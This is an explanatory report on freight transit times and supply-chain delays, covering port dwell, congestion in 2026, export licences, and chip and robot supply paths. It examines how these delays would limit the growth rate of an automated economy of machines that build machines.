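# Freight transit times and the speed of automated industrial growth

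## What is freight latency, and why does it matter for machines that build machines?

Freight latency is the time goods take to get from the supplier's gate to the user's gate, including the days they wait in ports, warehouses and customs areas. For example, a Texas factory that assembles humanoid robots might have finished frames and working software while the motors for the joints are in a container halfway across the Pacific. Even if the factory ordered enough motors and the supplier made them on time, it can't complete any robots until the container arrives.

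Tesla's plans for its humanoid robot, Optimus, come close to this picture. The company plans to build it in California and Texas. Wccftech's *Tesla's Optimus Humanoid Robot Mass Production Nears* reports that the Taiwanese firm Mirle has started to supply Tesla with joint modules and harmonic reducers, the compact gears that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Mirle is also setting up a joint venture in Thailand with a Chinese partner. *US humanoid supply chains pivot away from China* (Lin, 2026) describes the same shift among American robot makers generally, towards complete Taiwanese modules for actuators, the assemblies that each move one joint. DroneXL (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese suppliers are preparing capacity for Tesla in Thailand and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, partly to avoid American tariffs. Parts from all these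 places would still have to cross the Pacific to reach Tesla's factories.

Some buyers already pay a good deal to avoid waiting for freight. *Why U.S. Robotics Startups Are Stuffing Parts From China in Luggage*, an article in The Information, describes a San Francisco venture capitalist who went to Shenzhen with a shopping list from friends at robot startups. He sent the humanoids he bought home by ordinary shipment, but packed the parts that control motion, manage power and carry signals in his suitcase.

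### The terms

Suppose, for illustration, that the motors spend 30 days moving (transit time) and 10 days standing still (dwell time). The freight latency is then 40 days. Lead time is longer because it runs from placing the order to receiving the goods, so it also includes the wait in the supplier's queue and the time to make the motors. If those take another 35 days, the lead time is 75 days, and a faster ship would not shorten those 35 days.

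A tier is a level of suppliers. The firm that sells finished joint modules to the robot factory is in tier 1, the firm that sells motors to the joint maker is in tier 2, and the firm that sells magnets to the motor maker is in tier 3. Those firms are often in different countries. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of world capacity at 90% for the permanent magnets inside the motors but only 40% for precision bearings, with Japan at 25% and Germany at 20%. A single shoulder joint may therefore contain parts that crossed a sea before anyone assembled the joint.

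The lag τ is the time, in years, between making a good and putting it to productive use. It includes freight, installation and testing. Forty days of freight add about 0.11 years to the lag.

The replication cycle is the time an industrial system needs to produce and put to work a copy of its productive capacity. The doubling time is the time the economy takes to double. The two would be equal if the whole copy started work at the end of the cycle. If each new machine instead helps to build the rest as soon as it exists, the doubling time is shorter than the replication cycle. With steady compounding, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the yearly growth rate r, so a growth rate of 0.69 means one doubling a year.

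### A long route can carry a large flow

Latency is different from throughput, the quantity that arrives per day. Suppose a supplier sends 1,000 tonnes a day along a 40-day route. The user receives nothing for the first 40 days, then 1,000 tonnes every day, just as they would from a supplier across the street. The remaining difference is the pipeline stock, the goods in transit at any moment, which is 40,000 tonnes (1,000 tonnes a day times 40 days).

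A steady economy pays for that stock once, when it fills the route. After that, the 40,000 tonnes cost it only the interest on the money they tie up and whatever spoils or goes out of date on the way. Cutting the route to 20 days would release 20,000 tonnes once, but daily arrivals would then remain at 1,000 tonnes. Ordinary manufacturing can therefore tolerate weeks of ocean freight, because the financing cost is modest as long as the transit time is consistent.

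A sudden increase in transit time can stop a factory. Tesla suspended most production at its car plant near Berlin from 29 January to 11 February 2024 because it lacked components, as DW's *Red Sea attacks halt Tesla production at German plant* (2024) reported. Houthi attacks had pushed ships between Asia and Europe off the Red Sea route and round the Cape of Good Hope, and Tesla said the "considerably longer transportation times" were creating a gap in its supply chains (The Irish Times, 2024). If the voyage on the 40-day route becomes 14 days longer, nothing arrives for 14 days. Deliveries then resume at 1,000 tonnes a day, with 54,000 tonnes at sea instead of 40,000. A big enough buffer stock, goods held in reserve against late deliveries, can cover such a gap. Tesla's evidently was not big enough, but the two-week stoppage does not measure the delay caused by the detour, because its length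 also depended on what the plant had in its warehouse.

A growing economy is always in a milder version of that plant's position, because the pipeline never stops filling. If shipments on the 40-day route double every year, then on the day the supplier sends 1,000 tonnes, only about 927 tonnes arrive, because those goods left 40 days earlier, when shipments were smaller. The other 73 tonnes add to the stock at sea. A year later the supplier sends 2,000 tonnes, about 1,854 arrive, and the pipeline holds twice as much as it did.

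Those 73 tonnes again carry a financing cost, whether the cargo is shoes or machines that make machines, but the machines could also have been producing while they waited. The example takes the growth rate as given. It is harder to work out how much the waiting lowers the growth rate itself.

### Machines that build machines

Economies do not now double every year, mostly because the workforce cannot grow that fast. A firm can buy more machines, but beyond some point it has no one to operate them. If AI and robots could do the operators' work, machines could be used to make more machines, and growth would be limited by how fast the whole system of machines could copy itself. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought call the resulting acceleration an industrial explosion and expect it to happen in three stages. AI first directs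 human workers, for a one-time gain in physical output of perhaps tenfold. Robots then replace the workers in fully autonomous factories, and eventually very small machines build things at the atomic scale.

Freight becomes relevant in Davidson and Hadshar's second stage. They expect a whole array of factories that copies itself only as a group, rather than a single robot that makes another robot. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Those parts would have to travel between the factories, and the idea doesn't require the factories to be close together.

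The likelihood of any of this is disputed. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. It found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but considered high confidence unwarranted. It also left open questions about physical bottlenecks, and freight latency could be one such bottleneck. Growth would also start from a very low base. Fortune (2026) puts worldwide shipments of humanoid robots in 2025 at a little over 13,000, about 85% of them Chinese.

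### An initial doubling time of about a year

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast such a system would double at the start, with today's physical technology and abundant AI to run it. They call their work a rough research note and do not claim great confidence in the result.

The first compares what factories produce with what factories are worth. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, and all of that value takes the form of new factories, the stock doubles in about a year. For American manufacturing in 2022 they give value added of $2.6 billion and physical capital of $5.4 billion. Both should read trillion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US government's statistical agency for national accounts, puts value added that year at $2,668 billion, in the series that FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* table reproduces, and the net stock of manufacturing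 fixed assets at $5,464 billion, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. The slip affects both numbers equally, so the ratio survives: capital is worth 2.05 years of value added. (Their summary table also prints the ratio upside down, as value added over capital, but the text uses it the right way round.)

Davidson and Hadshar read this as a doubling time of about two years, but strictly it is closer to a replication cycle. If every new machine started work as soon as it was built, the growth rate would be 2,668 / 5,464, or 0.49 a year, and the doubling time would be 0.693 / 0.49, or about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the stock also wore out each year, the growth rate would fall to 0.39 and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years.

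The $5.4 trillion capital figure includes intellectual property as well as buildings and equipment. Poleg, in *What American Business Capital Is Made Of*, puts intellectual property at 15.1% of American business capital in 2024. At that share, manufacturing's physical capital would be about $4.6 trillion and the ratio 1.7 years. The true share in manufacturing is probably higher, since the chemical industry, which includes drug makers and their research, holds more than a quarter of the sector's assets. But the figure also leaves out a larger amount, the capital of the industries that supply factories with ore, electricity and transport. A self-reproducing economy would have to copy that capital as well.

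So the accounts alone give about two years. The reduction to one year comes from a judgement about AI. Davidson and Hadshar assume that workers directed as well as the best human workers would produce twice as much, and that better-run firms would produce three times as much. They lower the resulting sixfold gain to between two and four because new factories are hard to build quickly. Dividing two years by two to four gives six months to a year. They also weigh construction times of over a year for complex factories and the cost of labour, which the ratio leaves out, against the advantage of running day and night. The multiplier is the weakest part of the estimate, because productivity gaps between firms reflect products, locations and equipment as well as management, and AI could not close all of them by planning better.

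The second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three shifts, at twice the average worker's pace, does $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think the five-month doubling time is too short. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of output. An economy that doubles its robots in one year has to build the new factories out of one year's output, so that share becomes ten times as large. Factories also take a year or two to build, and a five-month doubling would leave only weeks to build them. Correcting for both problems raises the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the pay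 of human engineers and managers, which they suppose might be half of a robot's cost, lowers it to a year or less.

They give this method less weight than the first, which is reasonable because its result is sensitive to prices. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes that a $30,000 robot replaces one worker at $30 an hour around the clock, and calculates that it pays for itself in six weeks. Both calculations also use today's wages, which are unlikely to last once robots are plentiful.

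"About a year" is therefore a rounded figure with a wide range of uncertainty. Davidson and Hadshar write "on the order of a year" in the body of their note and "on the order of a few years" at the end of the appendix. Binder's growth model, which tracks purchases between several hundred American industries, also gives roughly a year, excluding construction delays. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years.

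Neither ratio includes a delay between finishing a machine and using it. Both estimate the no-lag growth rate, a, which is the rate at which the economy would grow if every good were usable the moment it was made.

### From a year to a month

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to start at a year and shorten as robots become cheaper with increased production. They guess that the number of robots will double between one and five times for each doubling of the growth rate. Moving from yearly to monthly doublings means raising the growth rate twelvefold, which would require 12 times as many robots at the fast end of their range and about 250,000 times as many at the slow end. They think doubling times of days or weeks are possible eventually, and point to fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses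 the case for weekly doublings.

Davidson and Hadshar caution that some other kind of capital, such as factories or infrastructure, might improve more slowly than robots and slow overall growth. Freight raises a related problem because learning curves of this sort describe how costs fall as output accumulates, and halving the cost of building a container ship does not halve the time it takes to cross the Pacific.

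If the economy doubles once a year, 40 days of freight latency is about a ninth of the doubling time. If it doubles once a month, it would be two and a half times as large by the time today's motors reached Texas, if it could keep up that pace while its motors were at sea. The 40 days is only a round number, and the actual transit time determines whether the delay matters in the first case and how much it matters in the second.

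## How long does freight take today, and where does the time go?

In the summer of 2026, a container from inland China took about 44 days to reach a factory in Texas, close to the round figure of 40 days. The ship took only 15 of those days to cross the Pacific. For more than half of the trip, the container stood still at the factory, in a port or in a rail yard.

### One container from Hefei to Texas

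Suppose the robot factory's motors come from Hefei, about 500 km by road from the port of Shanghai. The freight company Flexport (2026) publishes a weekly median of the time from when cargo is ready at the exporter's factory or warehouse to when the container leaves the destination port. For containers from Shanghai and Ningbo to Los Angeles and Long Beach, the median was 37.6 days in the week to 10 August 2026.

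Los Angeles is about 5,700 nautical miles from Shanghai, and a ship at 16 knots covers 384 nautical miles a day, so the crossing takes about 15 days. According to the Shanghai Shipping Exchange's *The average berthing time of ocean-going international container ships*, ships spent an average of 3.83 days at Los Angeles in December 2025, from reaching the anchorage to leaving the berth. Most containers are unloaded before the ship leaves, so three days is a reasonable estimate for the time from the ship's arrival to a container's unloading. The container then waits at the terminal. In June 2026 the Port of Los Angeles (2026) reported average waits of 3.1 days for containers leaving by truck and 4.5 days for those leaving by train from the dock.

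Loading and unloading a big ship can take days because it may exchange thousands of containers in one call. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025*, from the UN's trade and development body, reports that calls with 4,001 to 6,000 container moves average 1.1 minutes per container in American ports and 0.5 in Chinese ones. At those rates, 5,000 moves take almost four days in the United States and less than two in China.

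The ocean crossing, unloading and time in the terminal take 22.5 days. That leaves about 15 of Flexport's 37.6 days for everything before the crossing, and any split of those 15 is partly a guess. Trucking takes about a day. Packing, the export declaration and the wait for a truck might take three. Most of the remaining 11 days are spent waiting for the ship. Terminals typically require containers to arrive 48 hours before departure, and most services sail once a week, so a container that just misses one ship waits seven days for the next. The ship may also be late. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that ships were typically waiting two to three days outside Shanghai and Ningbo. Many ships then call at another Asian port or two before they cross.

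| Step | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Packing, export declaration, wait for a truck | 3 | Estimate |
| Truck to Shanghai | 1 | Estimate |
| Wait at the port, and the ship's other Asian calls | 11 | Remainder of Flexport's 37.6 days |
| Pacific crossing | 15 | Distance at 16 knots |
| Wait for a berth and unloading in Los Angeles | 3 | Shanghai Shipping Exchange, adjusted |
| Terminal in Los Angeles, including customs | 4.5 | Port of Los Angeles |
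| Train to Texas | 4 | Estimate |
| Rail terminal and last truck trip | 2 | Estimate |
| Total | about 44 | |

The transit time is about 20 days and the dwell time about 24, although a little of the 11-day wait counted as dwell is spent sailing between Asian ports. Trucking the freight directly from Los Angeles would save four or five days but cost more.

Europe is further away, and Flexport's median for Rotterdam in the same week was 57.6 days. A container for an inland factory then has to pass through another terminal. The World Bank's *Connecting to Compete 2023* (2023) found that containers for the Czech Republic spent an average of 11.4 days in the seaport in 2022 and another six at inland clearance terminals. Six days at an inland terminal and two on a train or truck would bring the trip from the Chinese factory to about 66 days.

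### Why published averages differ

The World Bank's figures come from 2.5 million container movements between May and October 2022, recorded by TradeLens, a tracking platform that covered about 20% of the world's container trade. Across all routes, a container took 44 days from entering the port of export to leaving the port of import. It spent over 60% of that time on ships and the rest in ports. (In its announcement, the World Bank (2023) garbled this, giving the whole 44 days as 60% of the time it takes to trade goods.)

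The World Bank's average matches the 44 days from Hefei to Texas only by coincidence. It leaves out both inland legs, but it includes many longer voyages and many containers that change ships on the way. It also covers an unusual period, when ports were still recovering from the pandemic and American import containers spent about seven days in port, compared with three to four and a half at Los Angeles in June 2026. However, the data may understate delays because, as the World Bank points out, firms that use advanced tracking tend to have better-run supply chains.

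Another software firm, e2open (2026), gives a worldwide average of 68 days for the second quarter of 2026. It starts counting when the exporter books space on a ship, which can be well before the goods are ready. Flexport's starting point, the day the cargo is ready, is better for the lag τ because a motor can't be idle before it is built.

### Voyage times by lane

The sailing times below are approximate distances divided by a typical speed, 16 knots for container ships and 12 for ore carriers. They leave out port calls, canal queues and bad weather.

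| Lane | Nautical miles | Days at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai to Los Angeles | 5,700 | 15 |
| Shanghai to New York by Panama | 10,600 | 28 |
| Shanghai to Rotterdam by Suez | 10,500 | 27 |
| Shanghai to Rotterdam by the Cape of Good Hope | 13,900 | 36 |
| Port Hedland, Australia, to Qingdao (ore) | 3,600 | 12–13 |
| Tubarão, Brazil, to Qingdao (ore) | 11,200 | 39 |
| Guinea to Qingdao (ore) | 11,300 | 39 |

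Comparing these sailing times with door-to-port measurements shows that waiting depends little on distance. In late February 2026, when most ships to Europe were still going round the Cape, Flexport put the median door-to-port time at 34 days to the American West Coast, 53.6 to the East Coast and 57.9 to North Europe. Subtracting the days at sea leaves 19, 26 and 22 days. The longest voyage takes more than twice as long as the shortest, but each route has roughly three weeks on top of direct sailing. These remainders are rough because they include extra port calls and because some services take other routes or sail at other speeds, but halving the distance to a supplier would clearly not halve the delivery time.

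According to e2open's *Latest report indicates year-over-year increase of up to 10 days*, the average time from Asia to Europe rose from 62 days in the third quarter of 2023 to 80 a year later, after the attacks in the Red Sea had begun. Thirteen of the 18 extra days were in transit and five were in the time around booking. The detour round the Cape of Good Hope adds about nine days at 16 knots. Extra port calls and crowded ports along the new route probably account for the rest of the increase in transit time.

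Ore carriers have simpler timetables because they usually load at one port and unload at another, with no containers to sort. Dry bulk ships spent a median of 2.7 days in port per call in 2024, according to UNCTAD, so a load of Australian ore needs about 18 days including both ports, and a load from Brazil or Guinea about 44. The Guinean figure has become more relevant since the huge Simandou mine began exporting in late 2025. Steel made from that ore involves about six weeks of freight before a mill rolls it into sheet.

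Oversized cargo takes even longer. A large power transformer, the kind that connects an industrial site to the high-voltage grid, can weigh 200 to 400 tonnes. It needs a ship with heavy cranes, a port that can unload it, and a special rail car or a trailer with dozens of axles. Road authorities have to approve the route, and engineers may have to check the bridges on it. A reasonable estimate for the trip from a South Korean factory to an inland American site is two to three months, including about one month at sea. Crews then spend weeks fitting parts, filling the tank with oil and testing the transformer.

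Today's buyers have little reason to care about the months that transport and installation take, because they often wait two years or more for the manufacturer to deliver. If automated factories cleared that backlog, those months would become a much larger share of the lead time.

### The spread around the average

The World Bank's 44-day average has a standard deviation of 10.5 days, so about one container in six would take more than 54 days if trip times followed a bell curve. Very long delays are more common than a bell curve predicts. At German ports in 2022, for example, half of the import containers left within 7.6 days, but the average stay was 10.2 days because a quarter of them stayed for 12.8 days or more.

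Ships account for most of the time, but the port of import contributes a disproportionate share of the variation, because a container there can wait for a document, a truck, a space on a train or an inspector, while a ship at sea keeps a fairly steady speed. The real spread is probably wider than 10.5 days, because the World Bank assumed in its model that delays on successive legs are independent. During congestion they are linked, since a late ship tends to reach a crowded port and miss the next connection.

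Ocean freight has become less punctual since. The software company Beacon examined 27,613 shipments from 2024 and 2025, according to eCommerceNews Asia's *Ocean freight punctuality collapses as delays surge* (2026). In 2025, only 13.9% arrived within 12 hours of the estimated time, down from 36% in 2024, and 47.4% arrived at least three days late, up from 18.1%. The data cover only Beacon's customers. A 12-hour window is strict for an ocean voyage, so the rise in delays of three days or more is stronger evidence that punctuality has worsened.

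The average shipping delay can understate how much buffer stock a factory needs. The analysts Sea-Intelligence found that 56.4% of container ships were on time in July 2026 and that the late ones were 6.06 days late on average, according to ITLN's *Asian port congestion drives sharp fall in vessel reliability* (2026). Counting the punctual ships as zero, the average delay was 2.6 days. A factory with 2.6 days of buffer stock would still have run short whenever a typical late ship was carrying its parts.

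### Why waiting grows sharply near full capacity

A port needs idle berths to clear backlogs. Suppose a port has ten berths and each ship stays one day on average. If ships use 65% of the berth time, 3.5 berths are free on an average day, and a backlog of ten extra ships clears in about three days. At 95%, only half a berth is free and the same backlog takes 20 days. More ships will probably arrive late or together in those 20 days, so the port may never catch up.

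Queueing theory gives the average wait if ships arrive at random and their stays vary widely (an M/M/10 queue, in the theory's notation):

| Berth time in use | Average wait for a berth | Time to clear ten extra ships |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1 hour | 3 days |
| 85% | 8 hours | 7 days |
| 90% | 16 hours | 10 days |
| 95% | 40 hours | 20 days |

In the model, raising berth occupancy from 65% to 90% lets the port handle 38% more ships but makes each ship wait about 15 times as long. Real ports differ from the model. Ships that keep to a timetable wait less than ships that arrive at random, and a port can run out of yard space or trucks before it runs out of berths.

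Recent data fit this pattern. PortCalls' *Global port congestion is worsening, but not for lack of investments* (2026) summarises an analysis by the shipping consultancy Drewry, which found that capacity at nine major ports grew by 21% between 2019 and 2026 while volume grew by 28%. That raises utilisation by about 6%, enough to take a port from 85% to 90% and double the average wait in the ten-berth example. Drewry found that actual waiting times worldwide nearly doubled over the same period.

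Sources disagree about the cause. Vincent Clerc, the head of the shipping line Maersk, blames about 15 years of lagging investment in terminals. Drewry considers it normal for private operators to fill their existing terminals before building more, and adds that they cannot pay for spare capacity on their own. The disagreement affects who should pay for extra capacity, but ports become fuller under either explanation.

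Queues are longer when ships arrive in bunches than when they arrive at random. If a typhoon closes a port for three days, the ships due on those days arrive together with the ships due on the fourth. The port unloads them one after another, and they reach the next port in a bunch as well. Meanwhile, containers pile up at the terminals, and workers have to move some to reach others.

A carrier can get a late ship back on schedule by skipping a port, but this delays the cargo due to be loaded or unloaded there. Containers waiting at the port have to catch a later ship. Those already on board for that port go on to another one and then need transport back. Schuler (2026), in *Port Congestion Ties Up 12% of Global Container Shipping Capacity*, notes that skipping a port can be more disruptive than cancelling a sailing in advance, which the shipper can plan around before the cargo leaves.

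Missed connections turn small delays into large ones. Suppose a container has to change ships in Singapore, and the weekly onward service leaves three days after the first ship is due. The container loses no time if the first ship is two days late, but it loses a week if the ship is four days late. The World Bank found that 44% of containers travelled without changing ships, while 38% changed once, 12% twice and 6% three times or more. The Hefei container avoids this risk by taking a direct service, but parts from smaller ports often don't have that option.

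### The congestion of 2026

In January 2026, the logistics company C.H. Robinson (2026) estimated that Long Beach was using 54% of its capacity and New York–New Jersey 65%, compared with 90–95% at major American ports during the crisis of 2021–22. Departures from Asia to Europe, however, were running an average of 12.5 days late in mid-December 2025, according to India Shipping News' *Xeneta Weekly Ocean Container Shipping Market Update* (2025), which quotes an analyst who blamed congested ports rather than cancelled sailings. Portcast's *Transit Time Trends Report Q1 2026* (2026) reports that ships from East Asia to northern Europe took five days longer than planned in the first quarter, when the Cape was still the normal route.

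Reliability varied widely between carriers. In February, Xeneta (2026) reported that Gemini, the partnership of Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd, had an on-time rate of 60% and an average delay of 1.5 days, compared with 9% and 6.6 days for the Premier Alliance.

On-time arrivals fell at all 14 of Asia's busiest ports in July. Only 21.0% of ships reached Shanghai on time, which Sea-Intelligence called the worst figure there in 14 years outside the extreme disruptions of the pandemic. At Ningbo, 34.6% were on time. Drewry's average wait for a berth was 1.63 days in August, and its measure of schedule reliability was 38%, which is not comparable with Sea-Intelligence's 56.4% for July. Typhoons disrupted schedules further, and low water in the Panama Canal limited how deeply ships could be loaded, C.H. Robinson reported in its September update.

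Knowler (2026) reported on 3 September that German dockworkers were walking out, Dutch unions were preparing to strike, and fewer than one in ten ships between Asia and Europe was on time (*Port strikes hit Europe as schedule reliability drops to single digits*).

Carriers kept changing their schedules. MarineLink's *HiFleet Schedule Watch* (2026) compares successive schedules received between 18 September and 8 October and counts 39 cancelled calls at Shanghai and 49 added or restored. This suggests that service was recovering, though HiFleet, which made the count, cautions that a planned call does not prove that the ship actually called. The constant changes were a nuisance for a supplier in Hefei even when they added calls, because its truck has to reach the right port before the deadline.

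At the start of October, C.H. Robinson estimated that congestion was tying up about 12% of the world's container ship capacity, the most in four years, Schuler reported. This means that ships with 12% of the fleet's container space were, in effect, queueing instead of carrying new cargo, not that trips took 12% longer. With those ships unavailable, space on the others is scarcer, so more containers wait on land.

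American imports reached a record 2.67 million TEU (twenty-foot equivalent units, the standard measure of container volume) in October. The trade data firm Descartes found an average delay of 6.3 days at ten American ports, up from 4.2 days in June, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *U.S. Container Imports Hit Record High as China Trade Surges* (2026). The delay at New York–New Jersey, which had plenty of spare capacity in January, was 8.1 days.

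Despite the congestion, Flexport's median time to the American West Coast rose by less than four days between late February and early August, from 34 to 37.6, and its median to North Europe hardly changed. The median to the East Coast rose much more, from 53.6 to 66.1 days, and more than six of those extra days appeared in a single week. A supply chain that depended on that route would have had to add almost two weeks of stock in under six months.

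Ships had begun returning to the Suez Canal by November. The logistics company DHL estimated that carriers planned to send about 60% of services from Asia to Europe through the canal (Schuler, 2026, *Suez Canal Return Won't Resolve Global Shipping Congestion, DHL Warns*). DHL expected the transition to take another six to 12 months, if security allowed. In the meantime, ships using the canal can arrive at the same time as ships that left earlier on the longer route, causing new bunching at ports. DHL's *Ocean Freight Market Update* (2026) reported that more than 10% of the fleet, or 3.6 million TEU, was still tied up in congestion that month. At some ports in the Persian Gulf, ships were waiting more than two weeks for a berth, as long as it takes to cross the Pacific.

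### Customs and export licences

Customs clearance often adds no time to the trip. An American importer can file the papers while the ship is at sea, and customs officers release most containers without opening them. An inspection can take from a day for a scan to a week or more if officers unpack the container. Holding one container in 20 for a week would add only about a third of a day to the average trip.

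In some countries the paperwork takes longer than an ocean crossing. In the World Bank's 2022 data, import containers spent an average of 20.9 days in Algerian ports, six days longer than the voyage from Shanghai to Los Angeles. The largest cause was that banks have to check each import against the country's currency rules before the importer can submit a customs declaration, so more cranes would have done little to shorten the wait.

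Export licence requirements can stop goods before they reach a port. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven rare-earth elements and of magnets that contain them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help the magnets in motors withstand heat. The commerce ministry has up to 45 working days (about nine weeks) to decide on an application, four times as long as the Pacific crossing. In May 2025 China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Elon Musk told investors in April 2025 that the restrictions were holding up Optimus, the robot in this report's opening example, because its arm motors use such magnets.

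The nine weeks add less delay if the exporter applies earlier. If the supplier in Hefei needed a licence for its motors and applied only once they were finished, the trip to Texas would grow from 44 days to 107. If it applied on the day of the order and took 35 days to make the motors, they would wait 28 days in its warehouse. If it applied early enough, they would not wait at all. But the exporter has to name the final user and the purpose in the application, so it cannot easily apply before it has a customer.

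That option was of little use in the spring of 2025, because the rule took effect immediately and applied to orders already in progress. In December 2025 the ministry began to approve general licences, which last for a year and cover many shipments to the same customer. A buyer covered by one can receive magnets until it expires without another nine-week review, so the freight latency is again only the time the container spends on trucks, ships and trains and in the yards between them.

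## How do delays add up across several tiers of suppliers?

The 44-day trip from Hefei to Texas brings one kind of part from one supplier. A robot needs parts from many suppliers, which in turn need parts from suppliers of their own. Transit times add up only when trips have to follow one another, not when they happen at the same time.

### Parallel and successive deliveries

A typical passenger car has about 30,000 components, according to the White House's *Strengthening America's Industrial Supply Chains* (2026). If each took 44 days to arrive, a factory that ordered them all on the same day would have them all after 44 days, while one that waited for each to arrive before ordering the next would need more than 3,600 years.

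Transit times add up when one supplier needs another's product, even if everything is ordered at once. Suppose a magnet maker ships to a motor maker, who ships to a joint maker, who ships to the robot factory, and each trip takes 44 days. The motor and joint makers can't finish their products until their parts arrive, so the three trips take 132 days, plus each firm's production time. Such chains are common. According to the White House, products that crossed more than one border made up about 42% of American trade in 2022, up about five percentage points from 2007.

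The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence to complete a product. At each tier, the next step cannot start until the last part arrives. If a robot's frame arrives after 60 days and its joints after 200, delivering the frame faster saves no time. Cutting the joints' time to 50 days saves 140 days rather than 150, because the factory would then be waiting for the frame.

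Parallel deliveries still cause some extra delay because their transit times vary and the factory must wait for the last one. Suppose a factory needs 20 containers before it can start, and their transit times have the average (44 days) and standard deviation (10.5 days) that the World Bank measured in 2022. If the delays are independent and follow a bell curve, the last container arrives after 64 days on average. With 100 containers, the average rises to 70 days. The effect is smaller if many of the containers are on the same ship, because they are then late together.

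### Why a 160-day path can mean an 80-day delay

In a simplified example, a product goes through four instantaneous stages of production, each followed by a 40-day shipment. The stages add 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the final value.

| Stage | Share of final value | Days of freight still ahead | Share × days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 160 | 16 |
| 2 | 20% | 120 | 24 |
| 3 | 30% | 80 | 24 |
| 4 | 40% | 40 | 16 |
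| Total | 100% | | 80 |

If the chain starts empty, the user receives the first product after 160 days. But only a tenth of the work in that product spent 160 days in transit. The largest share, the final 40%, spent 40 days. The value-weighted delay, which is the average time a dollar's worth of work waits before anyone can use it, is 80 days.

The pipeline stock gives the same number. The goods in the four shipments are worth 10, 30, 60 and 100% of the final product, and each shipment holds 40 days of output, so together they hold goods worth 4 + 12 + 24 + 40 = 80 days of final output.

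The critical path is the right measure for someone waiting for the first unit of a new product. For a chain that already delivers products every day, the value-weighted delay is more useful because it measures how much work is stuck in transit. The next section therefore starts from it to calculate the effect on growth.

The same time saving can also affect the two measures differently. Taking 20 days off the first shipment shortens the path by 20 days but the value-weighted delay by only two, because the goods on board are worth a tenth of the final product. Taking 20 days off the last shipment shortens both by 20. The value-weighted delay also depends on the order of the stages. If the same four stages added 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the value, the path would still be 160 days but the value-weighted delay would be 120.

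Prices are an imperfect measure of the work tied up in a part. The price of a chip in transit includes the chip designer's profit margin, which does not represent machines or robots that could have been doing something else.

### From polysilicon to server

The supply chain for the main processor in an AI server starts with polysilicon, the extremely pure silicon that wafer makers melt and grow into crystals. One of the few plants that make it pure enough for chips is in Michigan. Two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about 60% of the world's silicon wafers, according to *Semiconductors* (Platzer, Sargent and Sutter, 2020). The wafers then go to a fabrication plant, or fab, which builds the circuits on them. The most advanced chips are usually made in Taiwan, where TSMC produced well over 85% of them in 2022, according to the WTO.

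Fabrication takes about 100 days, which the ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives as a possible cycle time for 5-nanometre chips made with older lithography. Newer lithography removes some steps, but the newest chips need more steps. Another plant in Taiwan then cuts up the wafer and packages each processor with stacks of memory, many of which come from South Korea. A factory in Texas builds the servers. The other times in the table are estimates.

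| Step | Place | Production days | Freight to the next step | Freight days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | Michigan | not counted | Truck and ship | 40 |
| Blank wafer | Japan | 30 | Air | 4 |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | 100 | Truck | 1 |
| Packaging and testing | Taiwan | 40 | Air | 5 |
| Server assembly and testing | Texas | 20 | Truck to the data centre | 3 |
| Total | | 190 | | 53 |

The whole path takes 243 days, and freight accounts for 22% of it. Fabrication and packaging together take 140 days, which is within the four to six months that CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* gives for making a chip. The memory also takes months to make, but this can happen while the processor is being fabricated, so it adds no time to the path if both start early enough.

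Polysilicon accounts for 40 of the 53 days of freight, and it is the cheapest item on the list. The silicon in a wafer costs a few dollars, while a finished wafer of advanced chips sells for well over $10,000. After fabrication, everything travels by truck or plane. DP World's *Million Dollar Pallets* explains that chips are so valuable that sending them by ship would tie up too much capital.

The value-weighted delay is therefore about nine days, against 53 for the path. Platzer and colleagues cite an industry estimate that design and fabrication each add 45% of a chip's value, and that assembly, testing and packaging add the other 10%. The design reaches the fab over the internet, so only fabrication and packaging count here. Nine days of freight follow fabrication, and eight follow packaging. The estimate is old, and packaging is a larger part of the cost of today's AI processors, but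 the weighted delay would be between eight and nine days however the value was split between the two.

This applies only to the processor. The server's metal case and power supplies can come by sea, and so can a robot's motors, which weigh more than chips and cost less per kilogram. For these parts the value-weighted delay would be weeks.

### Does a chip cross 70 borders?

The table shows three border crossings, from the United States to Japan, from Japan to Taiwan and from Taiwan back to the United States. A much larger number is widely cited. Isaacs (2025), of the Semiconductor Industry Association, testified to a US Senate committee that a chip "could cross international borders approximately 70 or more times" before reaching the customer, and that its components could travel more than 25,000 miles. Both numbers come from a 2020 report by the consulting firm Accenture and the Global Semiconductor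 Alliance.

The figures of 25,000 miles and 70 border crossings would be hard to reconcile if one chip made all the crossings in succession. Each crossing would average about 360 miles, roughly a quarter of the distance from Tokyo to Taipei. The timing would not work either, because a chip that takes six months to make and spends 100 days in one fab would have to cross a border almost every day for the remaining 80 days or so.

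CSIS interprets the same estimate differently, as the total number of borders that a chip's various inputs cross. That is plausible, since the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Beyond Borders* (2016) describes one American chip company with over 16,000 suppliers, more than half of them abroad. Their gases, chemicals and spare parts cross many borders, but mostly in parallel. *Semiconductor duty stacking*, an article on the trade site VentureOutsource, gives four crossings for one chip between the start of the wafer and delivery.

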